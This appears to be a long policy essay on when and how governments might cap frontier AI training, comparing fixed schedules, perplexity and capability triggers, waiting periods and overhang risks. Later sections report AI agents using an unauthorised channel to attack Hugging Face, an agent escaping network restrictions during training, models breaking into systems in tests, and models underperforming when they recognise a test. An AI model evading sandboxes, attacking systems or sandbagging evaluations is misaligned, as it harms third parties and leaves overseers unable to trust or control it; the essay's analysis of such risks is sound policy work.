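Set-up time affects the result as much as the forecast does, and estimates of it vary a lot. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could act almost immediately, while MIRI expects its treaty to take one or two years. Readers of Katja Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) disagreed about this too. One thought that the government could get 80% of the way by telling the big American companies to stop and working out the details later. Another expected a first round of negotiations to fail, and a later one to produce a pause that began two years after the talks. The table applies three set-up times to the simulation:

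| When the government decides | Chance of being late: 6 months to set up | 18 months | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Close to 0% | 22% | 73% |
| In 6 months | 6% | 40% | 83% |
| In 1 year | 22% | 58% | 89% |
| In 2 years | 58% | 83% | 97% |

The accepted chance of being late shouldn't be an arbitrary round number, because it follows from the costs of the two errors. Suppose that each year of being late costs nine times as much as each year of being early. Postponing the start a little saves one unit if the cap would have been early and costs nine if it would have been late. These balance when the chance of being late is one in ten:

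accepted chance of being late = cost of a year early ÷ (cost of a year early + cost of a year late)

A government that plans on the median is therefore treating the two errors as equally bad. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, takes a much more cautious approach. Its *Mitigating pause failures* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule that, with an uncertain deadline, one should do what would be best if the deadline were the shortest possible. Following this rule means accepting no chance of being late. It also makes most of the forecast irrelevant, since only the earliest conceivable date counts, and forecasters can always conceive of an earlier one.

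The calculation changes if the harm from starting late can't be undone, because starting a week late may then be as bad as starting a year late. In that case, a government should have the cap in force as soon as the chance of reaching the danger level in the coming year, multiplied by the harm from being late, exceeds the harm from another year under the cap. If being late is a hundred times as harmful as a year under the cap, any chance above 1% is enough. In the simulation, the chance is 6% in the first year.

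### The argument from unequal errors

Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, makes this argument without the arithmetic. Gloor thinks slowing down too late is irrecoverably bad, whereas slowing down too early might still be fine. If transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) is more than a decade away, it matters little if some developers evade the restrictions, because they cannot yet do catastrophic damage. Since nobody can be confident that transformative AI is so distant, Gloor argues that governments should restrict large training runs almost as soon as possible.

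The wide spread of dates supports the claim that nobody can be confident. The claim that an early start does little harm is much easier to dispute, but Gloor makes it more plausible by proposing a cap with exceptions, which would let a panel of experts authorise a larger run if they considered it safe and important. He also accepts a short delay if it leads to much better rules, since sloppy rules could block later improvements.

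One objection to early limits is that large training runs now make later progress more gradual. Gloor divides the growth of training compute into two phases. In the first, developers spend more each year and chips also get cheaper. In the second, developers are already spending as much as they are willing or able to, so runs grow only as fast as chips improve. If a developer reaches transformative AI in the second phase, earlier spending will have left no room for a sudden jump. If this happens while spending is still rising, faster progress now only brings the danger forward. The objection therefore supports rejecting a cap only if we are fairly sure that transformative AI will take more compute than companies can soon afford. Spending was still rising steeply in 2026, so the first phase had not ended, although the largest companies were close to spending more than their operations brought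 in.

Others prefer to wait for "crunch time", when models are almost dangerous and it is clear what to do. Gloor replies that governments may not notice when this period begins, and cannot make it last. Algorithms keep improving under a cap on training, so the only way to gain time is to impose the cap before the danger is obviously close.

The longer a government waits to cap training runs, the less delay the cap achieves. In the earlier illustration, the danger level is 2 OOM away, compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year and algorithms improve by 0.5. Without a cap, developers reach the danger level in 22 months. If a government freezes the size of the largest run today, better algorithms alone take four years to reach it, a delay of 26 months. If the government waits a year, only 0.9 OOM remains and the same freeze delays developers by less than 12 months. Each year of waiting therefore reduces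 the delay by 1.2 years, which is the growth rate of compute divided by the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 10× a year, each year of waiting reduces the delay by only about seven months, but only because a fixed cap achieves less delay to begin with.

### Options that close

Barnett gives a reason to think that starting too late cannot be undone. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including the spread of chips to countries that refuse inspections and a war between the United States and China. He judges four of them reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies, six difficult to reverse, and five almost impossible to reverse. The last five include algorithmic progress and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, a term he also uses for models that could help build one.

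Training such a model is hard to undo because a government can't prove to other governments that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. The files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Training also creates many copies, since developers spread the model across many chips and regularly save its state. A company or a rival state might have taken a copy before inspectors arrived.

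Barnett adds that none of the 15 has a visible point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will first be able to speed up AI research on its own. A government that waits for a clear sign may recognise it only after passing that point, so he recommends acting early.

The early steps he recommends to governments are more modest than a cap. They include tracking existing chips, keeping chip-making in few countries, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, requiring companies to report on their models' abilities, and starting talks with China. He considers the burden of taking these steps today relatively small and says they do not amount to a halt. His argument strongly supports starting the preparations now but gives less support to starting the cap itself. The two are still connected, because some of the losses he lists continue during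 the preparations. For instance, governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it begins.

Grace argues for starting the pause itself. She doubts that anyone can stop AI development at the exact moment they decide it's necessary. She expects stopping to take a while, with the danger growing in the meantime. She also rejects the idea that a society has a fixed amount of "pausing credit" that it should save for later. She thinks many people don't support a pause because they believe it is impossible, and that pausing once would show it is possible and create the systems needed to do it again.

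Some of her readers weren't persuaded. One pointed to the pandemic, which taught governments how to impose restrictions but also left many people opposed to them. Another thought a badly timed pause could backfire, for example if China caught up while the risk was still visibly low. That reader saw about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. There is little evidence on either side. The US government acted quickly when it held back individual models in 2026, but companies could still train new ones.

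### The surgical pause

Supporters of a "surgical pause" want to stop development just before it becomes dangerous, for as long as the leading developers can sustain the pause. They reason that safety research is more productive when researchers can work on advanced models, and that a pause that binds only some developers can last only until the others catch up. Starting early would use up this limited time while researchers have only weaker models to study.

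If only one country pauses, its lead limits how long the pause can last. AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the US stopped, since Chinese developers rely partly on American models and methods. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calculates the limit from differences in compute in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in four and a half. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, they catch up in one year and two years respectively.

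If a pause can last only a year, it can start too early as well as too late. This is a serious problem for Gloor's claim that an early start is harmless, and also for the surgical pause, which needs a much more precise forecast than anyone has. In the simulation, the most likely one-year period for reaching the danger level begins 18 months from now, and even that period has only a 37% chance of being the right one. Supporters of a surgical pause would rely on tests of the newest models instead of a calendar date, but they would still need to stop development almost immediately once the tests showed danger, and a limit that takes 18 months to set up can't do that.

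Under an international agreement, this argument for delay is much weaker. If all the leading developers stop, the length of the pause no longer depends on a rival's progress. AI Futures Project thinks that such an agreement could provide years and possibly decades of extra time. Carlsmith is less optimistic, because no country can easily check whether another is secretly working on better algorithms. He expects that a large coalition could hold AI back for at least a few years, but has serious doubts about decades.

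### Whether safety research benefits from waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds the value of late safety research into a mathematical model. He considers only the interests of people alive today. On average they have about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy whenever:

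(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. The calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Bostrom then allows for delay, during which safety research reduces the risk but people keep dying of other causes.

In this version, researchers make moderate progress until a system capable of superintelligence exists. Once they can study it, progress is very fast for weeks or months, then fast for about a year, and then the gains diminish. Under these assumptions, the best plan is usually to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or a few years before using it widely. In some cases, it is worth speeding up development to reach the fast progress sooner. A cap on training would instead lengthen the period in which researchers have only weaker models to study.

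In his model, Bostrom assumes a burst of fast progress, but he has no data on how large it would be. Gloor doubts that AI systems will help much with the hardest parts of safety research, because they will first become good at tasks that are easy to automate. But he concedes that GPT-3 made safety research considerably more useful, and he guesses that most researchers expect the next advances to help too.

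Bostrom and Barnett disagree more fundamentally about whether it is safe to train the dangerous system at all. Under Bostrom's plan, developers train it and then leave it unused while they study it. Barnett thinks that governments have largely lost control once the system exists, because they cannot verify what happens to the copies. The late pause is a good plan only if the developer can keep the model from being stolen, and from acting on its own, during the months of study. According to AI Futures Project, American companies' security is far from good enough to withstand a foreign state. If so, they would have to improve it greatly before Bostrom's plan would be safe.

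### What an early start costs

The case against starting early also depends on what people would lose under a cap. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure many of the diseases that kill them. Roughly, a delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than a person's chance of dying from something else during the delay.

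Carlsmith finds this condition easy to meet, at least for the first few years. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion. He puts the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, he concludes, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies if one cares mainly about the survival of civilisation, and the higher if one cares mainly about people alive today. Bostrom's model uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which makes waiting look more harmful. Carlsmith considers that rate too high.

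The condition depends on how fast the risk falls, so it affects when a cap should begin. Even a high risk doesn't justify a delay if researchers make no progress on reducing it, because a year without progress is a year of lost benefits. Advocates of an early cap therefore have to show that safety research on today's models is useful. The progress required is fairly small, though, since a risk that starts at 20% has to fall to 19% within a year.

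Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose existence may depend on avoiding a catastrophe. According to an online note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, important factors outside the paper also affect which timeline would be best. The paper is about the interests of existing people, but it doesn't represent all of their views. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

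An early start could also do harm by concentrating power. Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about domestic rules, since an aviation regulator can forbid a plane from flying without building planes itself. Regulating and building are harder to separate internationally, where there is no neutral authority and a powerful state or coalition might control both the limits and the most advanced AI. Preventing secret research on algorithms could require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. A cap that starts early probably has to last longer, which gives whoever runs it more time to abuse it. Democracies may also lose their lead if they restrain themselves and authoritarian states do not.

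These dangers are hard to compare with those of starting late, because unrestricted AI development can also concentrate power, in a company or in the first country to gain a military advantage. Carlsmith notes that a slowdown would give societies time to prepare for this. The concern about power is therefore a better reason to design limits carefully, for example with independent oversight and expiry dates, than to choose a particular start date. A weak early rule that only limits the largest domestic training runs would need little of the surveillance Carlsmith fears.

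### Simulations of different start times

AI Futures Project has simulated how AI would progress if a government started limiting training on different dates. Each simulation applies the rule that leaves companies at most 5% of their compute for improving their models, and keeps it in force indefinitely. The group assumes that published safety research helps companies build more capable models as much as another 5% of their compute would. The simulations use the group's own model of AI progress, with two team members' median assumptions.

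A key milestone in these simulations is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Starting limits earlier mainly delays this milestone. It also slightly слows the takeoff that follows, when AI systems improve rapidly by doing AI research. Whether starting earlier is worthwhile therefore depends on how much of the risk comes before the milestone rather than after it.

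The same pattern explains why a constant compute share adds most of its delay at low capability, which the group considers a drawback. As an invented example, suppose the next advance would take 12 months at full speed, but a similar advance would take only one month once AI systems do the research. If a constant share makes both take three times as long, it adds two years to the first and two months to the second. In the group's simulations, the nine-month rule for models used in AI research shifts the delay later, making progress faster at low capability and slower at high capability.

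The group prefers a later delay, which supports the surgical pause to some extent, but it doesn't recommend waiting until the last moment. It is confident that governments should slow development sharply no later than the arrival of the Automated Coder. Team members' median dates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting a sharp slowdown today would be clearly good, while others are neutral or only mildly in favour.

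The group argues that a plan to wait might fail because a government may change its mind, or because experts may agree that the milestone has passed only after developers have reached a more dangerous one. An early start also sets a precedent and gives officials practice. The group adds that slowing down while improving security might preserve more of the United States' lead than racing ahead with poor security, which could let China steal a very capable model.

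All members of the group support an immediate trial of milder rules, such as requiring companies to spend 5–20% of their compute on safety research that they publish. They also want governments to choose auditors in advance and agree on what access they will have. These steps cost much less than a cap, and they reduce the time needed to set one up. In the simulation, a government that needs 18 months to set up a cap and decides today has a 22% chance of being late. If it spends a year on preparations that cut the remaining set-up time to six months, it can decide a year from now with the same 22% chance. The cap would begin on the same day, but the government that prepared first would have another year of evidence about whether it needs one.

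## Fixed dates or measured triggers

A government can set a cap's start date and every later change in advance, or it can tie them to measurements, tightening the limit when models reach a certain level of capability and easing it when safeguards improve. A fixed schedule depends on a good forecast. Measured triggers require less foresight, but someone has to notice in time that models are approaching the dangerous level and have a restriction ready to impose.

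### What each kind of rule needs

Nardo's target of 0.2 OOM a year is an entirely fixed schedule, with a limit for every year until 2050. Developers can plan around such a schedule, and no official has to persuade a court or a rival government that a particular model is dangerous. But plausible inputs put the danger level anywhere from 0.6 to 6.7 years away, so a schedule written for the middle of that range may be years too early or too late. A fixed schedule also can't be adjusted for new information, such as faster algorithmic progress than the forecast assumed.

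A measured rule has to trigger well before the danger level, because effective compute keeps growing while evaluators test a model and officials act on the result. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger level just after a test. The necessary margin is then:

margin in OOM = yearly growth of effective compute × (years between tests + years to get a result + years to enforce the limit)

Suppose evaluators test every three months and take a month to report. The table shows how far below the danger level the trigger has to be for the middle and top growth rates from the earlier forecasts. The figures are illustrative.

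| Time to enforce the limit | Margin at 1.1 OOM a year | Margin at 1.6 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.5× | 6.3× |
| 6 months | 8.3× | 22× |
| 18 months | 100× | 860× |

If the limit takes 18 months to enforce, the trigger has to be set at one hundredth of the danger level. If the danger level is a hundred times the level of today's models, as in the opening example, today's models have already reached the trigger. A measured trigger is therefore a real alternative to a fixed date only if the limit can take effect within months.

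Some American bills would help with this. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of shutting those systems down. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could use that power quickly, but the wording sets the trigger close to the danger level, and the table suggests it should be well below.

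### Pachocki's limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measured limit for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

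log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss used in a scaling law. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens, so a lower value is better.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists OpenAI's own published figures beside the abilities that appeared at each level. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, as is usual.

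| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone passes it, and eventually on a series of such limits. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects AI systems to help produce a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring can improve. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he named neither the first limit nor a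 start date. He expects the next surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, but Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear that he did not propose that range as the ceiling.

A perplexity limit has one large advantage over a FLOP cap, which is that nobody has to forecast improvements in pretraining methods. If better methods let a developer reach 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the limit still stops the developer at 0.70, whereas a FLOP cap has to fall tenfold to have the same effect.

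However, perplexity misses most of what happens after pretraining. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, have almost the same log-perplexity in OpenAI's data. A limit just below GPT-4's value would have allowed all development of reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, so he would combine perplexity with other measurements.

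Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies, because OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own internal code and developers divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the score. To make its MAI-2 Base model comparable, Microsoft tested it on OpenAI's sample and divided the text into tokens the same way. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft suggests that a general comparison may require scoring per byte of text instead of per token, and test data that isn't OpenAI's.

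Nobody knows the lowest possible log-perplexity either. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the drawbacks Pachocki concedes. As models approach that floor, small improvements represent larger gains in ability. Not knowing the floor also makes it hard to forecast when models will cross a limit. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the log-perplexity above the floor. If the floor is 0.3, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes 0.4 OOM, or about four months at 1.1 OOM a year. If it is 0.6, the same step takes 1.3 OOM, or 14 months.

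### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, he called for mandatory tests and said that tougher rules might be necessary if AI became more dangerous, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September, he thought companies had to slow down, and he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up.

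*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

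The waiting period starts with an event and runs for a fixed time, so it needs no forecast of compute. Even if training took no time, a company that had to wait 90 days could go through only four generations of self-improvement a year, or six if it had to wait 60 days. Researchers would have at least the full waiting period to study each model before it helped build another.

The plan is much weaker than the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. Models used for research would be two to three and a half points behind the newest ones on Epoch's index, compared with about ten under the nine-month rule. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the proposed periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration, according to Common Dreams. Anthropic's own trial lasts only 14 days, though the company may lengthen it.

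A law would also have to define "much more capable". If it used a jump of five index points, a developer could train a series of models four points apart and never have to wait. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a waiting period would close this loophole.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps for managing the overall pace of AI. An agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would set capability levels above which nobody could train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't say what the levels should be.

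### The Institute for Progress and automated research

The Institute for Progress (IFP) would apply thresholds to research activities instead of models. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) frames pacing as an if-then rule. Companies would have a reason to move chips and staff out of automated research only after that research crossed a threshold for severe risk.

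Fist and colleagues worry more about how fast AI improves than about any particular ability. Anthropic's Mythos model brought a marked jump in cybersecurity skills, and automated research might produce similar jumps every week or even every day. A threshold could therefore apply to how fast capabilities are improving, or to how much research AI systems do without human oversight. They leave the threshold values to later analysis and want CAISI to write guidelines for managing rapid improvement.

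Much of the rest of their plan would make a rule based on measurements possible. They recommend giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and having companies report publicly how far they have automated their research. They chose steps that would be useful even if the danger never came. A compute cap doesn't meet that standard, because the burden of restricted training would remain even if the forecast behind the cap was wrong.

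Pachocki, Amodei, and Fist and colleagues do not give a number for the threshold. That is understandable, because nobody has observed the danger level. But until somebody sets a number, forecasters cannot estimate when a developer will cross the threshold, and companies cannot know whether they are allowed to start a training run.

### What stopped the companies in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. The first failure, the July break-in that preceded the employees' letter, was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according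 to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

In September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got past network restrictions during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the decision to resume rests on its own judgement.

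That month OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6 Astra's successor because the new model had done worse in safety tests, according to Exame. This was the clearest case of a measured trigger, and the trigger took effect only once the model existed.

Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In the autumn, it postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that, according to Amodei, no incident had caused this delay and Anthropic would extend it if security and safety hadn't improved enough by January. By then, the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its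 internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan website Freedom Bunker, that pause would last until detection of misuse improved.

None of the companies cited a compute forecast as a reason for stopping. They decided when to stop based on incidents, test results and their own judgement. A short delay also changes little, because at 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, effective compute grows by only about a third in six weeks.

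The pauses show that a single company can stop within days or weeks, far faster than a treaty could take effect. They give less reason to expect early warning, because OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company before the first pause began. Anthropic's delay is the closest to a planned rule, since it has a default date, a stated purpose and a review that can move the date. However, only Anthropic decides whether its progress is good enough.

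### A slow or noisy test

Basing a threshold on automated research requires knowing how much AI systems are speeding up research, and the best available estimate shows how hard that is. In November, METR published an assessment that Anthropic had commissioned. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the last year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic had the most useful evidence redacted because it might help competitors.

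The assessment looked back over a year, so a rule that took effect when progress doubled would have responded long after the acceleration began. Outsiders also can't check the estimate, and Epoch's separate measurements showed no acceleration as of August. A developer could cite Epoch to oppose a restriction that a regulator justified by citing METR.

A regulator can allow for noise in a test by setting the trigger lower. If the test's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, lowering the trigger by 0.5 OOM cuts the chance of missing a model at the intended level to about 5%. At a growth rate of 1.1 OOM a year, the trigger will then typically go off more than five months early. A rule based on a poor test is therefore either early or unreliable, just like a date based on a poor forecast.

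### A model that underperforms when tested

A test of ability shows only what a model did, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently or do worse on purpose. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them, and today's methods of checking their behaviour to get worse. This is a particular problem for limits triggered by test results, because the tests become more likely to mislead as models approach the level of ability they are supposed to detect.

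A count of training operations doesn't have this problem, since a model can't change how many its developer used. Perplexity should also be harder for a model to manipulate than an exam-style test, because the developer calculates it directly from the model's probabilities and can compare it with earlier stages of training. If a model has far more training compute and much lower perplexity than its predecessor but scores no better on dangerous tasks, a regulator could treat that as a warning that the tests may be missing something.

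Companies can also distort results. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that a determined company could game any risk report a law might specify, and says that outside evaluators working inside the companies have had less access than promised. A company whose next training run depends on a test can choose which version of the model to submit and how hard to work at getting the best performance out of it.

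Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that regulating model by model will fail because nobody can reliably determine what a model may be able to do later, and that Amodei's plan could legitimize dangerous development. Their objection is strongest against rules that let a developer proceed after passing a test, and much weaker against rules under which a test can only tighten an existing limit.

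### A jump between two measurements

Pachocki's own evidence includes a jump in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single chat thread. He thinks the same could happen in AI research. He also admits that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones.

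Testing more often helps only if there are intermediate models to test. Developers can test saved versions during a long training run, but those versions haven't been through post-training and may not show what the finished model can do. If no earlier model showed any sign of an ability, even daily tests would give no warning of it.

Limiting the size of each step gives better protection. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. A regulator could make this step binding by forbidding developers to train a model with more than four times the effective compute of the last one that evaluators had fully tested. At the current pace of 1.1 OOM a year, a fourfold step takes six to seven months. This limit doesn't prevent a jump, but it restricts how much untested growth can precede one.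 It also requires a good estimate of algorithmic progress to convert a step in effective compute into a number of operations.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Some of these problems arise because the rule applies to one model at a time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argue that the law should instead cover large developers, identified, for example, by their annual spending on AI research and development. They say much of the risk depends on what the whole company does, including how it protects its models and uses them internally. The compute behind a single model is also becoming a worse guide to its abilities as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and longer inference.

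A threshold based on spending would cover work that a FLOP threshold can miss, such as experiments, distillation, and several medium-sized runs that together produce one model. It would also spare a small company that can now afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. And regulators would know which companies the law covers before the next model exists, since annual budgets change more slowly than test scores. The Frontier Act similarly bases audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources, and Amodei would also apply his rules only to frontier companies.

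Such a law identifies which companies to watch, but deciding whether their next training run is legal still requires a cap, a capability threshold or an official with the power to refuse permission. Spending thresholds also become outdated, as FLOP thresholds do, because better methods reduce the budget needed to train a given model. Regulation of developers would therefore work best as a supplement to a limit on training, by giving inspectors access to the companies most likely to reach the danger level first.

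### A schedule that measurements adjust

A rule can use both forecasts and measurements because they fail in different ways. The forecast sets a default schedule, which applies unless somebody shows that it should change. Measurements then move the limit up or down.

Take the earlier example of a danger level at 5 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. A government that wants a tenfold safety margin starts with a ceiling of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. It plans for methods to improve 10× a year, so by default the ceiling falls to 5 × 10^26 after a year. During that year, auditors measure how much less compute a given capability now takes:

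| Measured efficiency gain over the year | Default ceiling (FLOP) | Adjusted ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 10× | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 30× | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| No reliable result | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |

The bottom row shows the main reason to combine the two. Under a purely measured rule, training continues without a limit if there is no reliable test result. The combined rule applies the default instead, which gives companies that want a higher ceiling a reason to help auditors get a result. MIRI's draft treaty does the reverse, letting an urgent change to the ceiling lapse unless both governments confirm it.

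Developers would have a reason to make progress look slow, because a low figure raises the ceiling. Auditors would therefore need the records of training runs, and should repeat some of the training. They could use perplexity to measure gains from pretraining and ability tests to measure gains from later training. The government could then act on whichever measure showed faster progress. Raising the ceiling should take stronger evidence than lowering it, for example two independent measurements several months apart, because setting it too high would do more harm than setting it too low. The same imbalance determines the start date.

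The start date can work the same way. Under the rule for choosing it, the government first picks a default date from the early part of its forecast. Suppose the danger level is 2.5 OOM away and the government expects effective compute to grow by 1.1 OOM a year. If compute grows that much in the first year, 15 months remain after that at the same rate. If auditors find growth of only 0.6 OOM, 38 months remain at that slower rate, and the government can postpone the cap. An unexpected result in a test of a dangerous ability would bring the date forward.

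Measuring growth in this way corrects errors about the rate of progress much better than errors about where the danger begins. A year of careful audits may show that effective compute grew by 0.6 OOM instead of 1.1, without showing whether the danger level was 1 or 4 OOM away at the start. Only the rule's ability tests provide evidence about that distance, and they are the part of the rule most likely to fail. The default schedule should therefore keep its safety margin even after several years of accurate growth measurements.

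## What happens to chips during a cap and after it

Any schedule for a cap, even one that is later adjusted using measurements, starts from a forecast of what developers would do without a cap. Once governments announce a cap, companies and states have reasons to buy, move and use their chips differently. The chips that pile up during the cap also affect how fast AI can advance after it ends.

### How companies and states respond

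A developer that learns of a cap 18 months in advance could spend that time training the largest model it can. In the earlier illustration with OpenAI's chips, a run that used all the research chips was 2.7 times as large as the run the company would normally choose. With growth of 1.1 OOM a year, a run of that size would happen about five months early. AI Futures Project also warns that companies might generate training data early and keep it until they can train again. A government could prevent some of this by forbidding unusually large runs from the day it announces the cap.

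No government has capped training, but American export controls show how companies respond to a shortage of compute. After the United States tightened the controls in 2024, Chinese companies became skilled at training models in foreign data centres. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that this remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and that smuggled chips provide another fifth. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have reportedly stockpiled advanced Nvidia chips. Many H200 chips are said to be in Hong Kong, and China could let them in if its shortage gets worse.

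Late in 2026, the US Commerce Department made remote access to chips much harder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases, and data centres elsewhere in Asia had more capacity than they could rent out. If these reports are right, the new rule slowed Chinese training, but only two years after companies found the loophole. The chips remain available to anyone who can find a legal way to rent them.

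A cap in one country also gives developers a reason to leave. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, thinks very strict American rules could drive the leading companies to try to move abroad, and that foreign rivals would gain even if the move failed. A rule like Aguirre's, which covers anyone who uses American-made chips, would leave the companies fewer places to go.

Companies that stay would have spare chips, which they could use to serve customers, and they could also buy fewer new ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all AI chips are used for research and development, a cap makes that work pointless, and customer demand grows 2.5-fold a year. Growing demand would then use up the spare chips in about nine months, and companies would start buying again. After three years, the stock would be 7.8 times its original size, compared with 15.6 times without the cap.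 The true effect would probably be smaller, because a cap on individual training runs would still allow experiments. But it could be larger if customers lost interest in models that had stopped improving.

### The overhang argument

Many people object to caps because chips and better methods accumulate while developers cannot train larger models. When the cap ends, developers could use all of these at once and make several years of progress in a few months. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. Stein-Perlman's essay shows that a cap causes such a burst only if several premises all hold.

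The argument depends on chips continuing to accumulate, which is likely under a cap on training runs but not under a policy that makes chips scarcer or more expensive.

It also assumes that the cap ends suddenly or that developers evade it. If the cap lasts and developers obey it, what they could do without it doesn't matter. A cap might end suddenly because the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a new government repeals it. A foreign breakthrough might also alarm politicians into abandoning it, much as the Soviet Union's Sputnik satellite alarmed the United States in 1957.

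The premise that developers can catch up is the hardest to judge. Stein-Perlman compares two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as the cap ends. In the other, they resume at their old rate, so a three-year pause leaves them permanently three years behind. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where.

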